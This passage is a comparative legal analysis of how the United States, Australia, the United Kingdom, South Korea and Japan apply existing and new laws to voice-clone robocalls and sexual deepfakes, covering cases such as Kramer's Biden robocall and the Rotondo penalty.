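Kramer's offence was displaying a false caller ID number. The FCC treated the cloned voice as evidence of intent and as a reason for a heavier penalty, but an impressionist who read the same script over the same caller ID would have broken the same law. If Kramer had displayed his own number, the FCC would have needed a different law to penalise him.

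Lingo, the company that first carried many of the calls, had broken a more technical rule. Phone companies must rate each call by how much they know about the caller's right to use the number. Lingo gave 3,978 of the calls the top rating because a corporate customer had certified that it checked its own clients' numbers. The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty and settled for $1 million in August 2024, according to its *Order* (2024). The agency did not have to show that Lingo knew about the fake Biden voice.

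Kramer has said he will not pay, and a later Supreme Court decision strengthened his position. In June 2026 the justices ruled 8–1 in *FCC v. AT&T* that the agency may issue fines without a jury. But Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) explains that, under the justices' reasoning, such an order creates no duty to pay until the government sues and a jury hears the case afresh. Kramer would therefore owe the $6 million only if the government sued him and won.

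### The acquittal and the voters' lawsuit

New Hampshire's attorney general, John Formella, opened an investigation the day after the calls and described them from the start as voter suppression. In May 2024 his office charged Kramer under two state laws, both quoted in the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). One makes it a felony to knowingly try to deter people from voting with "fraudulent, deceptive, misleading, or spurious" information. The other applies to anyone who places a call and "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate for office".

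In June 2025 a jury in Belknap County acquitted Kramer of all 22 charges that went to trial. He had admitted arranging the calls but testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it, according to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the recording never gave Biden's name and Biden had not entered the primary.

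The second argument has merit, because the impersonation law most naturally describes a caller who claims to be someone else, and Kramer never spoke on the call. The suppression law is much broader, so its wording does not easily explain the acquittal. The jurors may have accepted the straw-poll argument or believed that Kramer meant the call as a warning. The verdict does not show which, so it is weak evidence that old election crimes cannot cover cloned voices.

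The League of Women Voters and three people who had received the call also sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire. All three had recognised the call as a fake and voted anyway. The court's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explained that the acquittal did not block the suit, because the claims rested on different statutes and needed less proof. Each voter was entitled to $500 under the TCPA and $2,000 under state election law, and the magistrate judge recommended tripling each voter's total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly.

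A district judge accepted the recommendation in late 2025 and barred Kramer from similar campaigns. The League of Women Voters called the judgment a "critical precedent", but that overstates it. Because Kramer never appeared, the court took the plaintiffs' allegations as true. It also assumed without deciding that private people can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act. Another defendant could contest both the allegations and the right to sue. Kramer planned to defy this order too, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*.

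### Why the election commission wrote no rule

In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to make a rule that the agency's ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deliberately deceptive AI content. The FEC received more than 2,000 comments. On 19 September 2024 the commissioners voted not to write the rule, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). They instead issued an interpretive rule in which they described the ban as "technology neutral" and promised to apply it case by case. The interpretive rule passed 5–1 and does not have the force of law, according to AAPC's *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*.

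The FCC had also decided that an old law covered a new technology, but its decision had far more effect because the TCPA regulates how calls are made, so it covers almost any cloned voice in a robocall. The FEC's ban only stops candidates and their agents from posing as a rival candidate or party in a damaging way, and anyone from falsely claiming to act for a candidate to raise money. Kramer said he had acted alone, and he asked for no donations, so his call would probably fall outside both parts. The FEC could not have extended the ban to calls like his with a rule, because only Congress can widen the statute.

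The FEC's chairman, Sean Cooksey, still objected when the FCC proposed in 2024 to require disclosure of AI in political advertisements on television and radio. He said the rule would intrude on the FEC's authority. Two other commissioners pointed to the states, more than a dozen of which had passed laws on AI in campaign advertising that year, according to the FEC's *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 USC 30124* (2024).

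### State election laws in court

Texas acted first, in 2019, by making it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. California passed two broader laws in September 2024. AB 2839 let candidates, officials and others sue over "materially deceptive" election content, generally starting 120 days before a vote, and required labels on parody. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content.

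Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement using a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both laws. Federal judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 within weeks, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. He held that the law singled out speech by its content, so California had to show that nothing less restrictive would work. In his view, the state could answer false speech with more speech, and people with real injuries could already sue, for example for defamation. Kohls also argued that the required label would have filled his screen.

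Mendez struck down AB 2655 in the same month, but he held that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He therefore did not need to decide whether it violated the First Amendment.

A federal judge in Hawaii struck down that state's election-deepfake law on free-speech grounds in January 2026. Minnesota's law survived an early challenge in January 2025, but on grounds that don't settle whether it is constitutional. The judge found that Kohls lacked standing and that his co-plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited too long to ask for an injunction.

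These rulings support the constitutional explanation for using old categories much better than the history of sexual deepfakes does. Legislators tried a new category, but courts rejected it, leaving them with defamation and other existing law. Political speech has the strongest First Amendment protection, and it is hard to tell a parody of a candidate from a deception by the video alone.

The First Amendment leaves room for a narrower election law. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Kramer's suggestion that people who voted in the primary would lose their vote in November nearly fits that description. A law limited to such lies would cover his call but not Kohls's parody. It would also exclude most of the fakes that worry candidates, such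 as an invented confession or insult.

### Cloned voices as fraud

Using a cloned voice to ask for money raises fewer constitutional problems than election fakes do, and prosecutors and the FTC can already pursue the caller for fraud or deception. The FTC's impersonation rule, which took effect in April 2024, forbids posing as a business or government body in commerce. Such conduct was already illegal, but the rule lets the agency ask a court for civil penalties and for money to repay victims. In 2021, the Supreme Court had ended an easier way for the agency to obtain repayment.

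The rule has no provisions specific to AI, and it does not cover the impersonation of private individuals. It applies if a scammer clones the voice of a bank's fraud department, but if he clones the voice of a grandson who needs bail money, the FTC has to rely on its general powers. When the agency issued the rule in February 2024, it proposed extending it to cover individuals, citing AI-generated deepfakes as a reason. Neither version would cover Kramer's call, because he wasn't selling anything.

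The Treasury approached the same fraud through banks. In November 2024 its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network warned them that criminals were using deepfakes, especially fake identity documents, to get past checks on new customers. The alert listed warning signs, such as a customer who uses a webcam plug-in during a live video check or whose photograph matches one in an online gallery of AI-generated faces. It also asked banks to include a particular code in their suspicious activity reports so that investigators could find these cases. Money laundering laws already required banks to file such reports, so the Treasury needed no new power. This is a mild form of conversion, and it gives the job of noticing deepfakes to companies that can stop a payment.

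### The scammer and the toolmaker

Few of these measures reach the company whose software made the voice. A person who helps with a fraud is guilty only if he knows about the scheme and means to further it. Kramer said that neither the magician nor the calling company knew what he was planning. ElevenLabs, which supplied the software, was even further removed from the plan, and the FCC took no action against it in the order against Kramer.

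The FTC considered a lower threshold in its 2024 proposal on impersonating individuals, which would also have made it illegal to supply goods or services while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone would use them for unlawful impersonation. The agency asked whether this should apply to AI companies. That same year, it brought a case on a similar theory against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, objected that the FTC was condemning a tool merely because somebody might misuse it. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the agency set aside its order against Rytr.

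In September 2026 the FTC asked for public comment on platforms that profit from scam advertisements. Investigators have a better chance of proving what a platform knew than what a toolmaker knew, because a platform takes money for specific advertisements and may receive complaints about them.

The best argument for leaving toolmakers alone is that they usually cannot see the fraud happen. The sentence "Grandma, I've had an accident and I need money" could come from a film script, and nothing in the audio file shows who will hear it or what number will appear on the phone. The same software also serves people who have lost their own voices. For this reason, the FCC proposed exempting calls by people with speech or hearing disabilities from the TCPA's consent requirement in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). If a company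 could be liable because it had "reason to know" that some customers were criminals, it would have to monitor everyone's scripts and would probably refuse parodies like Kohls's. Determined scammers could switch to free models that run on their own computers, so much of the burden would fall on honest users.

This is a strong argument against holding toolmakers responsible for fraud they did not know about, but a weaker one against a specific duty to check that a person has agreed to have their voice cloned. A company can do that before it makes any audio, without guessing what the customer intends. People could still avoid the check by using free models, and legislators would need an exception for parody, but regulators would not have to prove that the company took part in a fraud. The FCC already enforces a comparable duty against phone companies, and it collected $1 million from Lingo,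 which had failed to verify a telephone number.

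## Online-safety regulators in Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia and the United Kingdom have each given a standing regulator authority over sexual deepfakes. An Australian who finds a fake nude of herself online can complain to the eSafety Commissioner, who can order the person who posted it to get it removed within 24 hours. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, checks whether platforms have adequate systems for dealing with illegal content. It cannot order the removal of individual posts, as Choose's *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X* points out.

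### From bullied children to fake nudes

Australia's online-safety regulator began as the Children's eSafety Commissioner, which Parliament created in 2015 to handle complaints about online material that seriously threatened, intimidated, harassed or humiliated a child. Parliament extended the office's remit to adults in 2017. In 2018 it gave the commissioner power to order that intimate images posted without consent be removed within 48 hours, and to ask a court for civil penalties. The Online Safety Act 2021 cut that deadline to 24 hours and added a complaints scheme for adults facing serious online abuse.

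Australia did not need a new agency for deepfakes because its law treats a fake intimate image the same way as a photograph. The law defines an intimate image as one that "depicts, or appears to depict" a person undressed or in a sexual act, in circumstances where people would expect privacy. Parliament adopted this approach in 2018, less than a year after the word "deepfake" first appeared.

Parliament could instead have left intimate images to the police, the privacy commissioner or private lawsuits. eSafety could do the job because it already took complaints and dealt with platforms, but it had that capacity only because Parliament had made it responsible for bullied children three years earlier. This resembles the self-reinforcing process that Pierson describes. Britain had no such office when it legislated against "revenge porn" in 2015, and it turned to the police. The contrast is consistent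 with Pierson's account, though two countries are limited evidence.

### The case against Anthony Rotondo

eSafety's first case for a civil penalty under the 2021 Act was against Anthony Rotondo, who posted 12 fakes of six Australians between November 2022 and May 2023. The facts come from the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)* (2025). The judge withheld the name of the website, but eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women* identifies it as MrDeepfakes, the site whose closure Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied.

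On 5 May 2023, after he had made six of the posts, eSafety emailed Rotondo a removal notice covering two of the images. He replied that he was not a resident of Australia and that the notice "means nothing to me". He then posted six more fakes, some in retaliation against people involved in issuing the notice. Australian law applied to him wherever he lived, because the people in the images were Australian residents, but eSafety had no practical way to make him obey.

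In October 2023 Rotondo came to Australia on holiday, and Queensland police arrested him over other matters. A week later he gave eSafety his login details, which allowed investigators to remove the images. The first two had been online for almost a year. Justice Longbottom accepted that they would probably never have come down without Rotondo's cooperation.

In September 2025 she ordered Rotondo to pay A$343,500. This included A$15,000 for each of the first five posts, A$18,500 for the sixth, and A$35,000 for each of the six that followed the notice. The other A$40,000 was for disobeying the notice and an accompanying direction. Each day of disobedience counted as a separate breach, so the theoretical maximum was about A$54 million. Rotondo said he had no money, so the government may have trouble collecting what he was ordered to pay.

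Rotondo, who represented himself, argued that the images were not defamatory and that the women would have to win defamation suits before a court could penalise him. The judge held that defamation was irrelevant. eSafety had to show that Rotondo had posted intimate images of Australian residents, and he had to point to some evidence of consent. As in Rana Ayyub's case, the harm did not depend on deceiving anyone. One of the people depicted had written in her complaint, "Even though it is clearly a fake video, I feel violated".

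### What the 2024 offence added

In September 2024 Australia made it a federal crime to transmit sexual material depicting an adult without the adult's consent, whether the material is real or fake. The maximum sentence is six years in prison, or seven if the offender also created or altered the material. Prosecutors must show that the offender knew about the lack of consent or was reckless about it. Earlier federal law relied on the offence of using a phone or internet service to menace, harass or cause offence. Its aggravated form, for "private sexual material", was a poor fit for fabricated images.

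The new offence did not apply to Rotondo's posts, which predated it. It also covers only transmission, so someone who makes fakes and keeps them on a laptop does not commit it.

Parliament added the crime without changing eSafety's powers. A person with at least three earlier civil penalty orders also faces the seven-year maximum. The civil route remains easier to use because eSafety needs to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities and can demand removal without waiting for a trial. But a court cannot impose a civil penalty on someone already convicted for substantially the same conduct.

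### Britain's revenge porn offence

The Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 made it a crime in England and Wales to disclose a private sexual photograph or film without consent and with intent to distress the person in it. The maximum sentence was two years. The offence was aimed at former partners who leaked real pictures. The Act expressly excluded images that were sexual only because someone had altered them, and images that placed the person in a sexual scene only through editing, as most face swaps do.

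This exclusion is more likely to have come from legislators writing the offence with leaked photographs in mind than from constitutional limits. Parliament faced nothing like the First Amendment, and it removed the exclusion eight years later.

The Law Commission, an independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, proposed a replacement in July 2022, with a basic offence of taking or sharing an intimate image without consent and without a reasonable belief in consent. More serious offences would cover people who meant to cause humiliation, alarm or distress, or who acted for sexual gratification. The commission wanted the sharing offences to include altered images but did not recommend making it a crime to create a fake and keep it private.

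Parliament adopted much of the sharing scheme in the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act made it an offence to share an image that shows "or appears to show" a person in an intimate state, regardless of motive, and set higher maximum sentences for the two motives the commission had singled out. It also repealed the 2015 offence.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then went further than the commission had recommended. Section 138 makes it a crime to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent or a reasonable belief in consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The Act received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, but the new offences took effect only on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill*. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* recounts that critics had accused the government of delaying,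 and that the controversy over sexualised images from the chatbot Grok prompted it to act.

### Consent or motive

The creation offence that British ministers announced in April 2024 targeted people who wanted to cause alarm, humiliation or distress. Lawmakers removed the need to prove that intention before Parliament passed the 2025 Act, as BABL AI's *UK Government Introduces Crackdown on 'Deepfakes' Creation* notes. The change makes a large difference to who can be convicted, as some invented cases show. In each, a man shares a realistic sexual fake of a woman who has not agreed to it.

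| What he does | If the law requires intent to cause distress | If sexual gratification is also enough | If the law requires only lack of consent and of reasonable belief in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts a fake of his former girlfriend to humiliate her | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Posts a fake of an actress because it arouses him | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Sells fakes of strangers for money | Not guilty | Depends on whether the buyers' arousal counts | Guilty |
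| Sends a fake of a colleague to friends as a joke | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Posts a fake after receiving a convincing forged message of consent | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |

Supporters of a motive requirement argue that prison should be for people who mean harm. A teenager who forwards a fake image in a group chat may be thoughtless rather than malicious, but under a consent test he could still get a criminal record. Their argument is stronger when someone makes an image privately, because the woman may never learn that it exists and the police may have to search someone's devices to find it.

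Supporters of a consent test answer that the harm to the woman does not depend on what the man was thinking, that motive is hard to prove, and that a motive requirement lets him say he was joking. Rotondo, for example, told police that making deepfakes was fun and a hobby, and said, "I think it's funny." Even without its exclusion of altered images, a test like Britain's from 2015 would have given him a plausible defence for his first six posts. His retaliatory posts would have been easier to prosecute. A prosecutor could also have quoted his remark that every woman should "live in fear", although he made it after his arrest.

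The argument for consent is much stronger for sharing. Courts can consider motive at sentencing, as the British offences allow and as Justice Longbottom did when she set higher penalties for the later posts. Prosecutors can also decline to charge a foolish teenager.

Whether privately creating a sexual deepfake should be a crime is harder to decide. Clare McGlynn, a British law professor who gave expert evidence against Rotondo, attributed the harm of sexual deepfakes to people sharing and viewing them. That is a good reason to punish sharing whatever the motive, but it does not directly apply to a file that nobody else sees. The argument for a creation offence has to be that making such an image is itself a violation, or that the file may leak. The risk of a leak is also a practical reason, because a creation offence lets police act before the image spreads.

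### How a crime becomes a platform's duty

In Australia, eSafety can take a man like Rotondo to court. Ofcom does not prosecute people who make or share fakes, and its authority over their images comes from a list of crimes attached to the Online Safety Act. The mechanism has four steps:

1. Parliament or ministers add an offence to the Act's list of priority offences.
2. Every platform within the Act's scope must assess the risk that people will use it to commit the offence or will encounter the resulting content there.
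3. The platform must take proportionate measures to reduce that risk and to keep people from encountering the content. It must also minimise how long the content stays up and remove it swiftly once it knows about it.
4. Ofcom recommends measures in codes of practice, and it can investigate and fine platforms that fail in their duties.

In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the two ministers explained that these steps go further than the duties for other illegal content. The letter also introduced amendments to add creating and requesting fakes to the list.

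Ofcom's responsibilities therefore grow with the criminal law. The original list included the 2015 revenge porn offence, which ministers later replaced with the broader sharing offence. This brought fakes within the priority duties. It also made the platforms' task easier, because moderators no longer have to guess whether the uploader wanted to cause distress. Consent is also hard to judge from a picture, but a complaint from the person in it is good evidence.

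The early "revenge porn" label led to a regulator less directly in Britain than in Australia. In Britain, the police handled revenge porn first. Ofcom, which had previously regulated mainly broadcasting and telecommunications, received its role through a much wider law on illegal and harmful content that covered intimate images among many other things. Ofcom had to change more than the FTC did to take on its new role, although it already had experience of regulating media.

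### Ofcom's measures of September 2026

In May 2026 Ofcom decided to recommend "hash matching" to certain platforms, and the measure took effect on 30 September. Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) explains that software converts a known image into a digital fingerprint, or hash, and stores it in a database. When somebody tries to upload the same picture or a similar version, the platform's system finds the match. Ofcom recommends a database such as StopNCII.org, which the charity SWGfL runs. A woman can make the hash on her own device without sending the picture to anyone.

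On 9 September Ofcom (2026) opened an enforcement programme to check compliance. A platform without hash matching must prove that it limits the spread of intimate images by equally effective means. The fine for breaking the underlying duties can reach 10% of global revenue. SWGfL is also Ofcom's partner in this work. Once platforms have connected to its database, switching to another approach will cost them more, which is one of the ways Pierson expects an arrangement to become entrenched.

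By 26 October, Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into two unnamed adult services, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several services were installing StopNCII's system, and several others had blocked UK visitors. Blocking reduces what people in Britain see, but a fake of a British woman may remain visible everywhere else.

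Hash matching is good at stopping copies of a known image. Without it, a victim may have to report the same picture again and again. It is much weaker against new fakes, because someone has to know about an image before adding it to the database, and a nudification tool can produce a new one in seconds that matches nothing there.

Britain is also introducing a 48-hour removal rule. The text ministers put to the House of Lords in April 2026 requires "proportionate systems and processes designed to take down" reported images, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The American rule applies to each valid request, but under the British wording a platform with good procedures could miss one image and still comply. This reduces the pressure on platforms to remove lawful pictures, but a victim has less to rely on if her report goes unanswered. Ofcom planned to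 consult on the details by the end of the year.

### Banning the tools

Ofcom had already fined a nudification site before Parliament banned the tools. In November 2025 it imposed a £50,000 penalty on Itai Tech, which ran Undress.cc, for not checking visitors' ages, and added £5,000 for failing to answer a request for information (Ofcom, 2025). Ofcom could treat the site as a publisher of pornography that children might see, but a site with perfect age checks would have met that duty without protecting the women whose photographs customers uploaded.

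Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, makes it a crime to build, modify, supply or offer to supply a "generator of purported intimate images". The generator can be a program, electronic information or a service. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Directors and managers are liable if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

Prosecutors need to show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the tool was for making these images. They do not have to prove that the supplier knew about any particular victim. An app that advertises "undressing" plainly meets this test, while a general image editor probably does not, even if some customers misuse it. A company that keeps selling an editor after it becomes notorious for fake nudes would be in a weaker position.

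Ministers said the ban would apply whether or not the people depicted consented to a tool's use. But the Act gives a defence to suppliers who can prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent non-consensual use. A service that lets adult performers edit their own pictures might therefore be lawful if it verifies who they are. This resembles a duty to check consent before cloning a voice, but here a supplier who fails to check can go to prison.

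The ban partly solves a problem the American removal duty leaves open, because a prosecutor can pursue a private image generator before a victim finds a picture. It will work best against companies with people or property in Britain. The offence also covers UK nationals and British companies acting abroad, but a foreign developer who never visits Britain could ignore it as Rotondo ignored his notice.

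### Chatbots that share nothing

The Online Safety Act mainly covers services that let users share content with each other and services that search the internet. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search multiple websites and it cannot generate pornography. If a chatbot meets the first two conditions but can generate pornography, its provider's main duty is to check users' ages. Ofcom could therefore investigate the platform X over Grok's images in 2026 but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

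In a March 2026 debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for children's safety online, said that a child entrapped by a chatbot has "nowhere to turn". Ofcom need not take up individual complaints, she said, and the police have nobody to pursue because they do not treat a chatbot as a person. An Australian-style complaints office would take up the child's complaint, but the police would still have nobody to pursue.

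The Crime and Policing Act gave ministers the power to extend the online safety rules to AI services. The power covers any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, and ministers may use it to reduce the risk of illegal content or of people using AI to commit priority offences. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a seven-week consultation on how, but not whether, to use the power. It proposed a new category of AI services regulated by Ofcom, as Reuters reported in *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026).

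Putting AI services under Ofcom is convenient, but the Online Safety Act's duties may not suit them. Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, argues that the Act is built around limiting the spread of content. Its risk assessments cover how easily, quickly and widely content may spread, which makes sense for a social network but not for a private conversation with software. Its main duties also concern content that another user may encounter. Rei-Anderson warns that extending the Act could burden sites that host open-source models and push companies to monitor private chats. Data protection law is another way to regulate these services, and the UK's privacy regulator was already investigating X and xAI.

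His objection is persuasive against extending the existing duties word for word, but less so against giving Ofcom the job, because ministers can write different duties for AI services. For example, they could require a company to test whether its image generator produces sexual fakes of real people, and that rule would not depend on anyone sharing the images.

The consultation also covers "tools that act on a user's behalf", according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), so a law on illegal content could bring autonomous agents under Ofcom. Many of the listed crimes require a particular state of mind. When a platform judges whether a bot's output is illegal, the current Act requires it to consider the state of mind of the person who can be assumed to control the bot. This test works for a spam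 account with an owner, but it gives no clear answer when a chatbot encourages a child to self-harm and neither the child nor the company intended it.

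## Sex crime in South Korea, obscenity in Japan

South Korea treats a sexual deepfake as a sex crime against the person shown. Japan has no specific offence for sexual deepfakes of adults, so its police have arrested the makers for defamation, copyright infringement and, since 2025, obscenity. Both countries had obscenity and defamation laws that could cover such images, but only South Korea added a new offence.

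### An offence placed next to secret filming

In March 2020 South Korea's cabinet approved an amendment to the country's main sex crime statute, the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes. From 25 June, the new Article 14-2 made it a crime to produce or distribute, against the will of the person shown, a fake that causes "sexual desire or shame". The maximum penalty was five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won (about $36,000), and seven years in prison for anyone who did it for profit, as Oh reported in *Face Synthesis 'Deepfake' Video Crimes Punishable by Up to 5 Years Imprisonment*.

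Legislators put the article on deepfakes directly after the one on taking sexual pictures with a camera (translation by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, KLRI). South Korea had treated secret filming as a sex crime since the late 1990s. In early 2020 the public was also preoccupied with the "Nth Room", a group of Telegram chat rooms where men sold sexual videos that they had blackmailed women and girls into making. Legislators therefore saw deepfakes as another kind of "digital sex crime". They could have left them to obscenity law instead. The official text of the sex-crimes statute, *성폭력범죄의 처벌 등에 관한 특례법* (법제처, 2022), even lists making and distributing obscene pictures among the "sexual crimes" it applies to.

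The first version of Article 14-2 applied only to people who acted "for the purpose of distribution", in the translation on the legal blog thanktolaw. A student who made a fake of a classmate and kept it on his phone committed no offence under it, and if police found the file, he could say he had never meant to send it. Jo and Jang's *Ex-Girlfriend and Unspecified Women's Sexual Exploitation 'Deepfake' Viewers Cannot Be Punished* describes a man who put his former girlfriend's face on another woman's body and spread the result on Instagram. Police arrested him, but the law did not cover people who only watched such videos.

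### The Telegram cases of 2024

Baek and Park (백 and 박, 2025) report in *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* that a sexual deepfake case at Seoul National University came to light in the first half of 2024, followed by one at Inha University in August and then by others among groups of schoolchildren. Members of Telegram groups were trading sexual deepfakes of people they knew, including classmates and fellow soldiers. Kim, in *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection*, dates the start of the national alarm to 19 August.

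By 25 September 2024, South Korean police had recorded 812 deepfake cases that year, compared with 168 in all of 2023, according to Star News Korea (2024). Of 387 suspects, 324 (83.7%) were teenagers. Most victims were women and girls in their teens and twenties.

A state-funded research institute counted 550 deepfake sex crimes in 2024, up from 31 in 2020 (Jung, 2026, *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people*). This full-year total is smaller than the nine-month one, so the two must use different definitions, and the steep rise is more reliable than either number.

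The National Assembly passed amendments on 26 September, with support from both the ruling and opposition parties. The amended Act, which the government promulgated on 16 October according to KLRI (2024), made these changes:

- Prosecutors no longer have to prove a purpose of distribution, as Resemble AI's *Deepfake laws around the world* notes, so making a fake privately is enough.
- The maximum for making or distributing one rose from five years to seven.
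- Doing so for profit, which had carried at most seven years, now carries at least three.
- Possessing, buying, storing or viewing a fake became a crime, with up to three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won.
- Threatening someone with a fake now carries at least one year.

South Korea's penalties, reported in Asia Economy's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials... Punishment Even for Possession*, are severe by international standards. In England and Wales, only magistrates' courts can try the offence of creating a fake, according to Bailie's *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (2026), a comparison of national laws for the Northern Ireland Assembly.

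Punishing viewers makes sense in these cases because makers were producing fakes for an audience in the chat rooms. The argument for longer sentences is weaker. Han Duck-soo, then prime minister, said that many offenders were teenagers who did not realise how serious the crime was. If so, raising the maximum from five years to seven will deter few of them, and teaching them that it is a crime might do more. The courts' sentencing guidelines for digital sex crimes, *디지털 성범죄 양형기준* (대법원, 2021), also apply only to defendants aged 19 or over, so they do not cover many suspects.

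### What came with the sex-crime label

South Korea already had officials and procedures for sex crimes, and the label gave victims of deepfakes access to them.

Since 2021, South Korean police have been able to enter chat rooms under false identities, with a court's permission, to investigate digital sex crimes against minors. The 2024 reforms strengthened their powers in those cases, and in 2025 the law extended undercover work to digital sex crimes against adults. In 2024, police therefore still could not go undercover to investigate a deepfake of a 20-year-old university student, even though it was classed as a sex crime.

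The Women's Human Rights Institute of Korea, a public body under the gender equality ministry, runs the national support centre for victims of digital sex crimes. The centre opened in 2018, when secret filming was the main concern. Its staff ask websites to delete images so victims do not have to search for copies themselves. They also refer people to counselling and legal help. One of the 2024 amendments made the state responsible for deleting images and helping victims recover.

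A communications standards commission handles removal orders. It reviews reported images and aims to have them deleted or blocked within 24 hours. This works for open websites, because the commission can ask Korean network operators to block them. It works less well for closed groups on Telegram, a foreign service, where many of the 2024 fakes circulated.

The sex-crime label also protects victims' identities, because officials who handle a sex crime may not reveal the victim's name, school or appearance. The Supreme Court of Korea (대법원, 2025) quoted this rule in a case that included deepfake charges. The practical advantage over Japan may be small, because Japanese police also withheld the actresses' names when they announced arrests in 2020.

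### Reputation and copyright in Japan

Tokyo police made Japan's first deepfake arrests in the autumn of 2020, over videos that replaced pornographic actresses' faces with those of celebrities. According to Monolith Law Office, the suspects faced charges of defaming a celebrity and infringing the film company's copyright. In November police arrested three more men for defamation. South China Morning Post's *Celebrity deepfake porn cases in Japan point to rise in sex-related cybercrime* reported that the men had allegedly made 215 videos and sold access to them.

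The copyright charge protected the owner of the original film. It carried the longest possible sentence, ten years, compared with three for defamation. But if the film company had licensed the footage, the charge would have failed, even if the celebrity objected to the use of her face.

Defamation at least concerned the celebrity. Ueda (上田) explains in *ディープフェイクと刑事法*, an article on deepfakes and criminal law, that Japanese courts had applied it to fake nudes long before deepfakes existed. In 2006 the Tokyo District Court ruled on "idol collages", photographs with a pop star's head pasted onto a naked body, and held that such a picture amounted to a false statement that the star had posed that way. In 2021 it used nearly the same reasoning for a deepfake, which it treated as a statement that the woman had appeared in an adult film. This looks like a modest case of path dependence, since a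 ruling about pasted photographs gave prosecutors a ready argument fourteen years later.

The defamation theory fitted some of the facts, since an agency that represents actresses and singers complained that people on social media were insisting the 2020 videos were real. But Ueda raises two objections. Defamation may not cover an obvious fake, which deceives nobody. A court must also find that appearing in pornography lowers a woman's social standing, which endorses the view that women ought not to appear in it. On that reasoning, a professional adult performer would probably have a weak claim if someone put her face into a film she had refused to make, because viewers already know that she appears in such films.

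Japan had two laws much closer to the idea of consent: a 2014 law against revenge porn and a 2023 law against secretly filming people's bodies. Ueda shows why neither covers deepfakes. The 2014 law protects the person whose body was photographed. In a face swap, that is the original performer, who usually agreed to publication, and not the woman whose face was added. The 2023 law likewise concerns acts of filming and the recordings they produce. Virginia had a similar problem with its 2014 law and solved it by broadening the meaning of "another person". Japan's parliament, the Diet, could have done much the same.

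### From defamation to obscenity

In October 2025 Tokyo police arrested a man from Akita who had allegedly sold about 20,000 sexual images of 262 women, including actresses and pop singers. The charge was displaying obscene images under Article 175 of the Penal Code, which carries up to two years in prison or a fine of 2.5 million yen, according to South China Morning Post's *Japan arrests man in first AI porn case involving deepfakes*. In January 2026 they arrested a second man, from Sapporo. Police found some 520,000 fake images on his computer and believed he had earned about 11 million yen from paid websites, according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo Police Arrest Man over Sexual Deepfakes of Celebrities*.

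The business model may help explain the change of charge. Subscribers to the Akita man's top plan could order images of particular celebrities in particular poses, so they knew the images were fake. That would have made it hard to argue that the images stated a false fact. An obscenity charge requires neither a false statement of fact nor a complaint from the celebrity.

Article 175 protects public morals. Japanese obscenity cases often depend on whether genitals are visible, which is why the country's legal pornography pixelates them. In 2021 police used obscenity and copyright law against a man who had used AI to reconstruct the pixelated parts of existing films (Gizmodo, *Deepfaking Genitalia Into Blurred Porn Leads to Man's Arrest in Japan*). He had not put anybody's face on another body. Article 175 applies the same obscenity test to his films as to a fake of a singer who did not consent.

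The table shows how the main charges apply to hypothetical cases in which a man publishes a realistic sexual image. It omits other laws that might apply.

| Image | South Korea: Article 14-2 | Japan: defamation | Japan: obscenity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit fake of an actress who never agreed | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| The same fake with a large "AI-generated" caption | Guilty | Doubtful | Guilty |
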